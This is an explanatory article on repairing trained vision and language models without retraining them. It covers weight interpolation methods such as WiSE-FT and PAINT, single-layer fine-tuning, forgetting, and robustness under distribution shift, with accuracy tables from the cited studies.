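# Correcting vision and language models by weight interpolation and single-layer fine-tuning

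## What does it mean to correct a trained model without retraining it?

A neural network gets its behaviour from training, which automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. If the trained network makes mistakes, its developers can train a new one from scratch on better data, or they can keep the network and change some of its numbers. Researchers call the second option correcting, editing or patching a model.

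In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) photographed a cat with a pink note that read "dog" and gave the photograph to CLIP, an image classifier that OpenAI had released in 2021. CLIP classified the cat as a dog. OpenAI had reported this weakness in March 2021, called it a "typographic attack", and noted that an attacker needs only pen and paper. Some units inside CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name or symbol. One of them responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, so OpenAI could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that unit.

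The weakness has persisted since the first CLIP models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark on which misleading text cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) addresses the same problem, using the example of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because the word "Goose" appears over the picture.

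A developer who wants CLIP to classify the cat as a cat also wants to keep the model's other abilities, including its response to written words, which helps with tasks such as detecting hateful memes. The developer therefore has to change one behaviour without changing the rest. This is hard because no part of the network is labelled "cats" or "notes".

### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a neural network as many small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and outputs a single number. The weights and some added constants, called biases, are the network's parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model, has 405 billion parameters, and the largest models have trillions. Here, θ stands for all the parameters together, and "the weights" refers to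 all of them, including the biases.

The units sit in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. A block is a group of adjacent layers that the designers treat as one piece, though many papers also call a single transformer layer a block.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ), which is large when the network's outputs are far from the right ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. Gradient descent then repeats one step many times:

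θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the change. Pretraining repeats this step on a very large general dataset and produces the original model, with weights θ₀. Fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and repeats the step on a much smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, producing the fine-tuned model, with weights θ₁.

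Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Training on a batch of cat photographs can therefore change weights that the model also uses to recognize satellite images. The loss doesn't measure any resulting damage because the batch contains no satellite images.

Most of the models that researchers have tried to correct are transformers. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or word-part of a text. For images, it uses one vector for each small square tile of the picture plus an extra one, the class token, that comes to stand for the picture as a whole. Each layer then updates every vector in two stages. If x stands for the vectors that enter a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

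u = x + Attention(x)

y = u + W_down σ(W_up u)

Attention lets each position draw in information from other positions. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Its first matrix, the up-projection W_up, maps the vector to a greater width. A simple non-linear function σ transforms the result, and a second matrix, the down-projection W_down, maps it back to the original width. (Many recent language models use two up-projections, one of which gates the other.) Both stages add their result to the existing vector, so the final output is a sum of contributions from all the layers. It may therefore be possible to change one contribution and keep the others. But later layers take the changed sum as input, so their contributions may change too.

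### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the model learned by predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text belonged to a given image. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the web pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together relative to those of mismatched pairs.

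After that, classification needs no further training. To sort photographs into cats and dogs, one feeds the text encoder "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and compares each resulting embedding with the embedding of the photograph. In symbols, with g for the image encoder, t for the text encoder and s_j for the caption of class j, the model picks the class with the largest similarity

⟨g(x), t(s_j)⟩

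This is zero-shot classification, in which the model sorts images into classes named in text without having trained on labelled examples of those classes. The pink note distorted this comparison by moving the photograph's embedding towards that of the dog caption.

The same computation is also an ordinary classifier. If the caption embeddings are the columns of a matrix W, the scores for all the classes are g(x)ᵀW. A conventional image model also has such a matrix as its last layer, but it learns the matrix from labelled pictures for one fixed list of classes. A model built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can sort pictures only into ImageNet's 1,000 categories until someone collects new data and trains a new last layer. CLIP's text encoder computes W from the captions, so anyone can name a new set of classes and immediately have a new classifier. Models that can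 serve many tasks in this way are called open-vocabulary.

A developer can easily lose this flexibility by accident when fine-tuning CLIP in the usual way. If the last layer is newly learned for traffic signs, the model can classify only traffic signs. Ilharco and colleagues therefore kept W exactly as the text encoder produced it and fine-tuned only the image encoder.

Zero-shot CLIP needed adapting for several tasks. OpenAI reported that it classified 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. It did only slightly better than chance at counting objects in a picture or estimating how close the nearest car was.

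### What fine-tuning can break

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and it is still a common concern. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), researchers taught language models a single made-up verb, "blorked", from ten sentence templates. Even for this small change, they added a penalty to the loss to keep the model's predictions close to the original's.

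A drop in average score understates what a model has lost. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered the score of Qwen-2-7B, an open language model, from 46.2% to 39.7% on a mathematics benchmark, a drop of 6.5 points. The model now failed 9.1% of the problems after solving them before fine-tuning, so roughly 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right, which hid part of the loss.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that forgetting should generally be counted this way, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterward, minus the share expected by chance. Without this subtraction, two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random would show 25% forgetting.

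With this measure they compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what they expected from the older literature, and was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. The word "catastrophic" therefore overstates the forgetting in well-run training today. It may also mislead about the cause. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for programming might respond to a question about a president with text that runs on into computer code, with the answer buried somewhere inside. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the test could no longer extract it cleanly. Fine-tuning can also weaken robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026).

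Fine-tuning can also make a model better at the task it was trained on but worse at the same task in slightly different conditions. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, studied such shifts using ImageNet and five variants of it. One variant is a new collection of photographs gathered to match the original test set. The others contain sketches, artistic renditions such as sculptures and paintings, household objects in varied scenes, and natural photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. An object keeps the same label in every set, and people do about equally well across such sets, but most models trained on ImageNet photographs do not. CLIP's accuracy held up unusually well before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on ImageNet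 tended to reduce this robustness.

### How to judge a correction

Suppose a developer fine-tunes CLIP on pictures with misleading notes. The correction must at least work on its target task, so CLIP should now correctly label pictures of the same kind that were not in the training data.

The correction should also extend to related cases, such as different handwriting or an animal that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. A table of exceptions that overrides the model's output for one particular photograph would fix the target without fixing related cases. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* that practitioners use such overrides, and that a picture of the same object from another angle is enough to make them fail.

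A developer can check only a sample of the retained tasks, which are the things the original model already did well. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used ImageNet to represent everything they wanted to keep. They got consistent results with four other image collections, which is reassuring about ordinary object recognition but weaker evidence about abilities that none of those collections test.

The last test is durability. Models in use go through further training and further corrections, and each of these can undo an earlier one. Mazzia and colleagues recommend going back after the final change and testing all the earlier ones again on the model as it then stands. (Researchers who edit single facts in language models call the first three requirements reliability, generalisation and locality, and have their own measures for them.)

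It is easy to do well on only one of these tests, since an unmodified model keeps its accuracy on all the retained tasks, and a model trained long enough on pictures of notes will do very well on pictures of notes. Some researchers combine the results into a single figure. Ilharco and colleagues average accuracy on the target tasks with accuracy on the retained ones, giving each equal weight. This is reasonable, but it treats a point lost on ImageNet as offset by a point gained on handwritten digits, and not every user of the model would accept that trade.

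### Two ways to limit the change

Retraining from scratch with the missing examples added would avoid much of this, since the model would learn the old and the new together, but it takes far more computation than fine-tuning. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the largest model of one type took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, or about 256,000 processor-hours. Ilharco and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took 2,000 steps of 128 images each. Many people who work with an open model could not retrain it even with enough computing power, because its makers released the weights but not the data.

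Software developers have long handled a similar problem by sending out a patch, a small change to a program already in use, and Ilharco and colleagues borrowed the term. Sinitsin and colleagues had already used "neural network patching" in 2020 to describe repairing single mistakes. Networks are somewhat harder to patch than the comparison suggests, because a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, whereas a network's knowledge is spread through its weights in a form that nobody can simply look up.

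Weight interpolation does without finding the fault. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target task, with all the weights free to move, and then builds a third model whose weights are

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The weight difference θ₁ − θ₀ is everything that fine-tuning changed, and the mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.50, then at α = 0.5 the new model has 0.45. The method scales every weight's change by the same fraction. This takes almost no extra computation, and the developer can try many values of α on held-out data without training again. It is not obvious in advance that the new model will be good, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights, and a model halfway between two good ones could well perform badly.

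In single-layer fine-tuning, the developer picks one layer, block or matrix and runs gradient descent on that part alone, so the weight difference is exactly zero everywhere else. In language models, the chosen part is often a down-projection matrix. The developer assumes that changing this part can produce the new behaviour, and may also assume that the old behaviour came from it.

However, freezing most of the network doesn't guarantee that the model stays accurate on other data. The oldest version of the method trains only the last layer, the classifier, and leaves the encoder unchanged. Wortsman and colleagues report that this raised a large CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered its average accuracy on the five ImageNet variants from 73.3% to 71.8%.

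## Can averaging old and new weights keep a fine-tuned image model robust?

Training only the last layer of a large CLIP model lowered its accuracy on the ImageNet variants by 1.5 points, and training all of its weights lowers it more. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on ImageNet, its accuracy there rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on the five variants fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. (The slightly lower starting figures given earlier are OpenAI's own measurements of the same model.) A developer who tested the model only on ImageNet would see the gain but miss that it had become worse at recognising sketches, sculptures and household objects.

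Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT ("weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning"), interpolates weights after ordinary fine-tuning. The last layer starts as CLIP's matrix of caption embeddings, and fine-tuning adjusts either that layer alone or the image encoder as well. The developer then combines the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ into a final model with weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. This model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

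### Measuring robustness

Accuracy on the variants is not a good measure of robustness on its own, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the variants too. Wortsman and colleagues therefore used effective robustness, a measure that Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on a variant closely. If one replaces each accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)) and plots one against the other, the models fall roughly on a straight line. Let β(a) be the accuracy under shift that this line predicts for a model with ImageNet accuracy a. The effective robustness of a model f is then

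ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

where Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference data, here ImageNet. To take invented numbers, if the line predicts 55% for models that score 80% on ImageNet, a model that scores 80% and 60% has an effective robustness of 5 points. Taori and colleagues found no training technique that consistently gave models much effective robustness across these shifts. Zero-shot CLIP was the first model to have it.

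By this measure, ordinary fine-tuning hurt robustness more than the 4.8-point drop suggests. The line predicts higher accuracy under shift for a model at 86.2% than for one at 76.6%, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy under shift fell.

### Better than both endpoints

Wortsman and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent, with the large CLIP model (ViT-L/14@336px):

| Test set | Original (α = 0) | Average (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
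|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| New photographs matched to ImageNet (ImageNet-V2) | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| Sketches (ImageNet Sketch) | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Household objects (ObjectNet) | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| Photographs that an earlier model misclassified (ImageNet-A) | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five variants | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

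The averaged model was more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned model on every test set. The exact value of α mattered little, since every value tested from 0.45 to 0.75 beat both models on ImageNet and on the variants. Accuracy peaked at 77.4% on the variants, with α = 0.35, and at 87.1% on ImageNet, with α between 0.6 and 0.7. A smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, scored 63.0% on the variants at α = 0.5, compared with 58.1% before fine-tuning and 53.8% after.

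The averaged model did better than a compromise between the original and fine-tuned models, which one can get without averaging any weights. Choosing between the two models by coin toss for each image would score halfway between them, at 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the variants. The averaged model scored 5.4 points higher on ImageNet and 5.9 points higher on the variants.

The success of averaging is surprising because when two networks start training from different random weights, their average usually does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model started from the original, which apparently keeps it in a region where all the models on the straight line back to θ₀ are good. The gain on ImageNet itself is even more surprising, since fine-tuning adjusts the weights specifically to do well on ImageNet photographs, yet going halfway back to the original weights improved accuracy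 on new ImageNet photographs. The same thing happened on six other datasets, including ones of food, textures and car models, where α = 0.5 beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.7 to 2.8 points.

### Two models with different mistakes

The gain is easiest to understand if only the last layer changes. The encoder then gives the same vector g(x) in both models, and

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

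so averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the scores. Averaging the scores of several classifiers is an old technique, called ensembling, and it helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes.

Wortsman and colleagues measured how often the original and fine-tuned classifiers disagreed while one of them was right. They found considerable disagreement of this kind on ImageNet and its variants, even though the two classifiers share an encoder. They then checked which classifier the averaged model agreed with in these cases. It more often agreed with the fine-tuned one on ImageNet and with the original on the variants, except for ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet by design. The difference in margin, the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores, explains this pattern. The margin was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the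 original under distribution shift.

Suppose that two such classifiers choose between "cat" and "dog" for two images. All the scores here are invented:

| Image | Original | Fine-tuned | Average (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | cat 2.1, dog 1.9 (wrong) | cat 1.0, dog 4.0 (right) | cat 1.55, dog 2.95 (right) |
| Sketch of a cat | cat 4.0, dog 1.0 (right) | cat 1.8, dog 2.4 (wrong) | cat 2.9, dog 1.7 (right) |

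Each classifier gets one image right, and the average gets both right, because each classifier is wrong by a small margin and right by a large one. Any α between about 0.07 and 0.83 would classify both correctly, which may be why the real models performed well across a wide range of values. But averaging can't correct a mistake that one model makes by too large a margin. If the fine-tuned classifier had given the sketch 0.5 for "cat" and 5.0 for "dog", the average would have been 2.25 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", and the sketch would have been misclassified.

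Wortsman and colleagues also combined CLIP with another image classifier, a Noisy Student EfficientNet-B6. Because the two have different architectures, the researchers averaged their scores instead of their weights. With three-quarters of the weight on the EfficientNet, accuracy rose from the EfficientNet's 86.5% to 87.0% on ImageNet, and from 62.3% to 72.9% on the variants. This supports the idea that differing mistakes matter, since the two models had no training in common. However, averaging scores requires running two networks for every image. The explanation is exact only when fine-tuning changes just the last layer. When it changes the whole encoder, the averaged model's scores no longer split into two parts, and the result also depends on the shape of the path between the two sets of weights.

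### Could more careful fine-tuning do as well?

ImageNet accuracy doesn't reliably show which fine-tuning settings are better, so a developer can't depend on it to find less aggressive settings that might avoid the damage. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller CLIP model for ten passes through the data at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet and as much as 8 points apart under shift. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy can also favor a less robust model. Increasing the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points and lowered it under shift by 8.

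Fine-tuning can also be made gentler by stopping early, making fewer passes over the data, lowering the learning rate, or adding a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which discourages the weights from moving far from the original. None of these methods reached the curve that weight interpolation traces as α varies. At the same ImageNet accuracy, they were less accurate on the variants.

Only a moving average of the weights matched it. This method keeps a running average μ alongside the model during fine-tuning and updates it after each step:

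μₜ = γμₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)θₜ

Here θₜ is the model's weights after step t and γ is a number just below 1. If the average starts at the original weights, so that μ₀ = θ₀, then after n steps it equals

μₙ = γⁿθ₀ + (1 − γⁿ)θ̄

where θ̄ is an average of the weights along the way, with more weight on the later ones. This is weight interpolation with α = 1 − γⁿ and θ̄ in place of θ₁, so it is not surprising that the two perform alike. With γ = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, for example, γⁿ is about 0.37 and α about 0.63. Weight interpolation is more convenient, since the developer can fine-tune once and choose α afterwards. The two also combine, and interpolating between the original and a moving average sometimes improved robustness further.

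### Where the gain shrinks

Six further shifts give a less uniform picture. At α = 0.5 Wortsman and colleagues measured:

| Shifted test set | Original | Average | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 95.9 | 95.5 | 86.5 |
| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 66.5 |
| Small photographs, first re-collection (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.5 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| Small photographs, second re-collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 88.8 | 93.4 | 91.3 |
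| Satellite images, worst region (FMoW) | 23.8 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| Wildlife at new camera sites (iWildCam) | 15.5 | 46.1 | 39.9 |

The wildlife figures are macro F1 scores, and the other figures are accuracies. The F1 score for a species combines how often the model is right when it names that species with the share of that species' pictures it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, which gives every species equal weight.

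The averaged model beat the fine-tuned model on every robustness test, by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and lost at most 0.3 points on the data that each model was fine-tuned for. But the largest gain, on YTBB-Robust, recovered only most of what fine-tuning had lost. On both video sets, the original model did better than the averaged one, at least with α = 0.5.

The same default, α = 0.5, had drawbacks for some other models. ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP, lost 1.9 points on ImageNet compared with its fine-tuned version, though it gained 3.4 on the variants. BASIC-L, a stronger model of the same type, scored 83.4% on the variants at α = 0.5, against 84.1% for the original. At α = 0.2 it would have scored 85.0% and still matched the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, but a developer can't find that value from ImageNet alone. The best α also depended on the amount of data. When Wortsman and colleagues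 had only one labelled image per class, low values of α, which keep the weights close to the original model's, worked best. With more images, the best α rose.

### Tests since 2025

WiSE-FT is still a standard baseline for new fine-tuning methods. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that WiSE-FT scored 64.4% on four ImageNet variants with CLIP ViT-B/16, compared with 59.5% for the original model. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports a similar gain on three variants, where the averaged model scored 66.6%, compared with 62.6% for the original and 60.4% for the fine-tuned model. But on two collections of unusually hard natural photographs, the averaged model scored 50.0%, lower than the original's 52.5%.

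*The Geometry of Robustness* also covers adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image to cause an error. Under attack on eight other datasets, the averaged and fine-tuned models both got 0% right, and the original model averaged 0.13%. Wortsman and colleagues had studied only natural shifts, and there is no reason to expect averaging to produce robustness to attacks when neither the original nor the fine-tuned model has it.

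Averaging adds little to fine-tuning methods that already preserve the original model's knowledge. *StarFT* (2025) introduces one such method, which shows the model captions with irrelevant details, such as "in the mountains", during fine-tuning and penalises it for responding to them differently from the original. Averaging raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on four variants from 58.8% to 62.5%, but raised StarFT's only from 64.4% to 64.5%. CaRot, which trains the model to match a moving average of itself, stayed at 63.4%. This is probably because these methods already do during training what averaging does afterwards. On this evidence, a developer who can choose the training method can do slightly better than WiSE-FT, and one who already has an ordinary fine-tuned model can still gain several points by averaging, with almost no extra computation.

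A more serious failure comes from Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, who tested α = 0.5 on CLIP ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned the model on one style of picture and tested it on three others. After training on photographs, averaging raised accuracy on the other styles from 60.2% to 68.9%, and after training on sketches it raised accuracy from 62.4% to 75.2%. Both results beat the original, which scored 65.8% and 72.8%. On iWildCam, where the original scored only 12.7, averaging lowered the fine-tuned model's score at new camera sites from 36.4 to 31.1. (The paper labels the score macro F1 in one table and micro F1 in another, but the original's figures are identical in both, so the comparison probably holds.)

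This contradicts the 6.2-point gain that Wortsman and colleagues found on the same task. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues attribute the failure to the weakness of the original model. That may be part of the reason, since averaging moves the weights halfway back to a model that can hardly do the task. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the original was almost as weak in the earlier experiment, at 15.5. Wortsman and colleagues used a larger CLIP model and wrote captions by hand for this dataset, while the later team used a single standard caption. Either difference might matter, but neither paper isolates their effects.

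### Camera traps over time

All these tests depend on someone choosing α sensibly. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) applies weight interpolation to SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, for finding fashion products. Its developers tried ten values of α and chose the one that did best on the same benchmarks they used to evaluate the model. They argue that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. Their argument is reasonable if later data resemble the benchmarks, but in many uses they don't.

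For example, in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected pictures from 546 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Each trap's pictures covered at least six months, which they divided into periods of about 30 days. They let a model learn from all the pictures up to the end of a period, then tested it on the next period. Their original model was BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-type model that can name over 800,000 species. They measured accuracy for each species and averaged the results so that common animals would not dominate.

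Without any fine-tuning, BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% accuracy on 161 traps but scored between 50% and 80% on another 162. On 20 traps with a wide range of starting accuracies, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at every trap and reduced average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%.

Jeon and colleagues found two causes. The two most common species account for about 71% of the pictures at a typical trap, so the model trains on very few examples of the rest. The seasons also change the vegetation, the light and the mix of animals from one period to the next. Even a model trained on pictures from all the periods did worse than the original on 214 of the 546 traps, so change over time is not the only problem.

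They got much better results by changing the fine-tuning itself. They corrected the loss for the number of pictures of each species and used LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices. On the same 20 traps, this combination reached 82.2%. They tried weight interpolation only after this, on 50 other traps, where it raised the improved recipe from 79.8% to 83.2%. A model trained on all the periods, including later ones, reached 87.0%, so interpolation closed almost half the gap.

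That gain is an upper limit on what a user could expect. Jeon and colleagues chose the best interpolation setting using future data, which nobody has when deploying a model. They also chose the 50 traps from sites where training on all the periods had beaten the original model, which favours adaptation. They applied interpolation only to the improved recipe, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging alone could have fixed the ordinary fine-tuning that did badly. A simpler adjustment, which raises the scores of species that were rare or absent in the latest period, did slightly better than interpolation, at 83.7%, though its setting was also chosen using future data.

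## Can the same averaging fix a single weakness in an image model?

WiSE-FT works with one list of classes, which appear under different conditions. Repairing a weakness, such as CLIP's poor performance on traffic signs, is harder because a single model has to handle both the target task and the retained tasks, which have few or no classes in common. Ilharco and colleagues adapted weight interpolation to this case and called the method PAINT, for "patching with interpolation".

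In PAINT, the developer first fine-tunes the image encoder on the target task while keeping the classifier fixed. They then interpolate between the original and fine-tuned weights at a range of α values and measure each resulting model's accuracy on two sets of validation images, one from the target task and one from a retained task, usually ImageNet. The patched model uses the α with the highest average accuracy across the two sets.

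### Why the classifier stays fixed

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of the captions. If fine-tuning can change the caption embeddings, it can lower the loss by moving either the image embeddings or the caption embeddings. Moving the caption embeddings for 43 traffic signs helps only with those signs, because CLIP computes the embedding of any other class with the unchanged text encoder. If the caption embeddings are fixed, fine-tuning can lower the loss only by moving image embeddings towards those of the captions that describe them. The text encoder therefore still works with the new image encoder, and a user can type in the names of classes that were not in the fine-tuning data.

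Ilharco and colleagues compared fixed and learned classifiers on handwritten digits, satellite images and photographs of scenes, and found a negligible difference in accuracy. Keeping the classifier fixed speeds up training, because the text encoder has to process each caption only once.

Averaging works without a text encoder. Ilharco and colleagues took conventional classifiers trained only on ImageNet, added ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9, fine-tuned them on digits, and averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The averaged models reached over 99% accuracy on digits and lost less than one point on ImageNet. But they have outputs for only 1,010 classes, so they can't apply what they learned to any others.

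### Nine weak tasks

Ilharco and colleagues looked for tasks on which training a new last layer beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 10 points. They found nine: car models, textures, traffic signs, scenes, two sets of satellite images, handwritten digits, house numbers, and the distance to the nearest car. This selection guaranteed room for improvement, but it also favoured tasks for which CLIP's embeddings already held much of the necessary information. The results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks for which that information is missing.

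When a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, was patched on each task separately, accuracy on the target task rose by 15 to 60 points and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. The largest gain was on the distance task, where the original model chose correctly among four options 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The smallest gains were on car models and scenes, where the original already scored 78% and 68%.

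The results for a smaller model, ViT-B/32, on handwritten digits show why such a good trade is possible:

| α | Digits (target) | ImageNet (retained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3 | 63.4 |
| 0.10 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| 0.25 | 95.7 | 62.4 |
| 0.50 | 99.4 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain on digits comes in the first quarter of the way to the fine-tuned model, while most of the damage to ImageNet accuracy comes later. At α = 1, ImageNet accuracy is below 50%, and the model is hardly better on digits than at α = 0.5. An interactive demonstration by Ilharco and colleagues shows the same pattern when the retained task is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When α is about 0.25, the model gains around 50 points on digits and loses almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

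Stopping fine-tuning early, lowering the learning rate or penalising movement away from the original weights gave about the same trade-offs as varying α, but each new trade-off required another training run. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in pretraining, did slightly better than PAINT on digits and one set of satellite images but worse on scenes. It also needs some of the pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP. Retraining from scratch with the digits added to the pretraining data also worked very well, but pretraining ViT-L/14 takes about 10,000 times as much computation as patching it.

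### Larger models give up less

Let S(α) be accuracy on the retained task and T(α) accuracy on the target. Ilharco and colleagues measured the price of using one model for both as

½[max S(α) + max T(α)] − ½ max[S(α) + T(α)]

where each maximum is over α. The first term lets each task have its own best α, and the second makes the two tasks share one. The price is zero if the same α is best for both.

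This loss of accuracy was smaller for larger CLIP models. Fine-tuning also changed the larger models less. Their weights before and after fine-tuning pointed in more similar directions, and so did their embeddings of ImageNet pictures, plausibly because a model with more weights can fit new data by changing each one only a little. The smaller model still improved more when Ilharco and colleagues patched one model on all nine tasks together. The average of target and ImageNet accuracy rose by 19.7 points for ViT-B/32 and by 15.8 for ViT-L/14, because the smaller model had started much lower.

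Four CLIP models built as ResNets, an older design that passes small filters over the image instead of using attention, gained less from patching than transformers of similar size. The larger ResNets again did better than the smaller ones.

### Several repairs in one model

A model usually has more than one weakness, and Ilharco and colleagues tried three ways to repair all nine in a single model. Joint patching merges the nine datasets, fine-tunes once and interpolates once. Sequential patching takes the tasks one at a time and starts each from the last patched model:

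θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + αₖ(φₖ − θₖ₋₁)

where φₖ is the result of fine-tuning θₖ₋₁ on task k. Parallel patching fine-tunes nine copies of the original separately and adds up their scaled weight differences:

θ = θ₀ + Σ αᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Joint patching needs all the data at once. Sequential patching suits a developer who discovers weaknesses one after another. Parallel patching lets separate machines or teams do the training. In the table below, combined accuracy is the average of ImageNet accuracy and mean accuracy on the nine targets, and the sequential figures are averages over three random task orders.

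| Method | ViT-B/32 combined | ViT-B/32 ImageNet | ViT-L/14 combined | ViT-L/14 ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 75.5 |
| Parallel | 62.5 | 60.1 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| Sequential | 65.8 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 73.3 |
| Joint | 74.1 | 61.5 | 83.8 | 75.2 |
| A separate model for each task | 76.1 | 63.4 | 84.4 | 75.5 |

Joint patching came within about half a point of ten specialised models for ViT-L/14, and within two points for ViT-B/32. The jointly patched ViT-B/32 also beat the original ViT-L/14, which needs 12 times as much computation per image.

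Interpolation made the greatest difference when tasks were patched one after another. Without it, sequential fine-tuning left the small ViT-B/32 model's combined accuracy 4.6 points lower than before any repair. With interpolation after each task, combined accuracy rose by 11 points, but ImageNet accuracy fell by 8 points. A single repair had lowered the large model's ImageNet accuracy by only a fraction of a point. The gap between the patched model and separate models for each task also widened as Ilharco and colleagues added tasks. A developer who expects to make many repairs in turn should use a large model, or keep the old training data and patch jointly.

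Parallel patching was probably weak in part because of how the researchers set the coefficients. Searching over nine separate values of αᵢ was too expensive, so they gave every task the same value, which meant that each weight difference entered at no more than one-ninth of its full size. With only two tasks they could afford to try every combination. For digits and satellite images, the best pair of coefficients gave ViT-L/14 a combined accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 86.9% when the two had to be equal. An automatic optimiser reached only 87.0%, so good settings existed but were hard to find cheaply. (Researchers have since added separate weight differences in language models too.)

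### Classes that were not in the training data

To test whether fine-tuning on some classes also helps with others, Ilharco and colleagues split each of the nine datasets into two halves with different classes, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose in all nine cases, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. It rose from 79.9% to 87.2% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, and from 72.8% to 88.9% on house numbers.

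They then patched the model on one dataset and tested it on a related one:

| Patched on | Tested on | Original | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | 58.6 | 68.9 |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 76.4 | 93.2 |
| Satellite images, 10 classes (EuroSAT) | Satellite images, 45 classes (RESISC45) | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| Satellite images, 45 classes | Satellite images, 10 classes | 60.2 | 70.4 |
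| Handwritten digits | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 76.4 | 77.5 |
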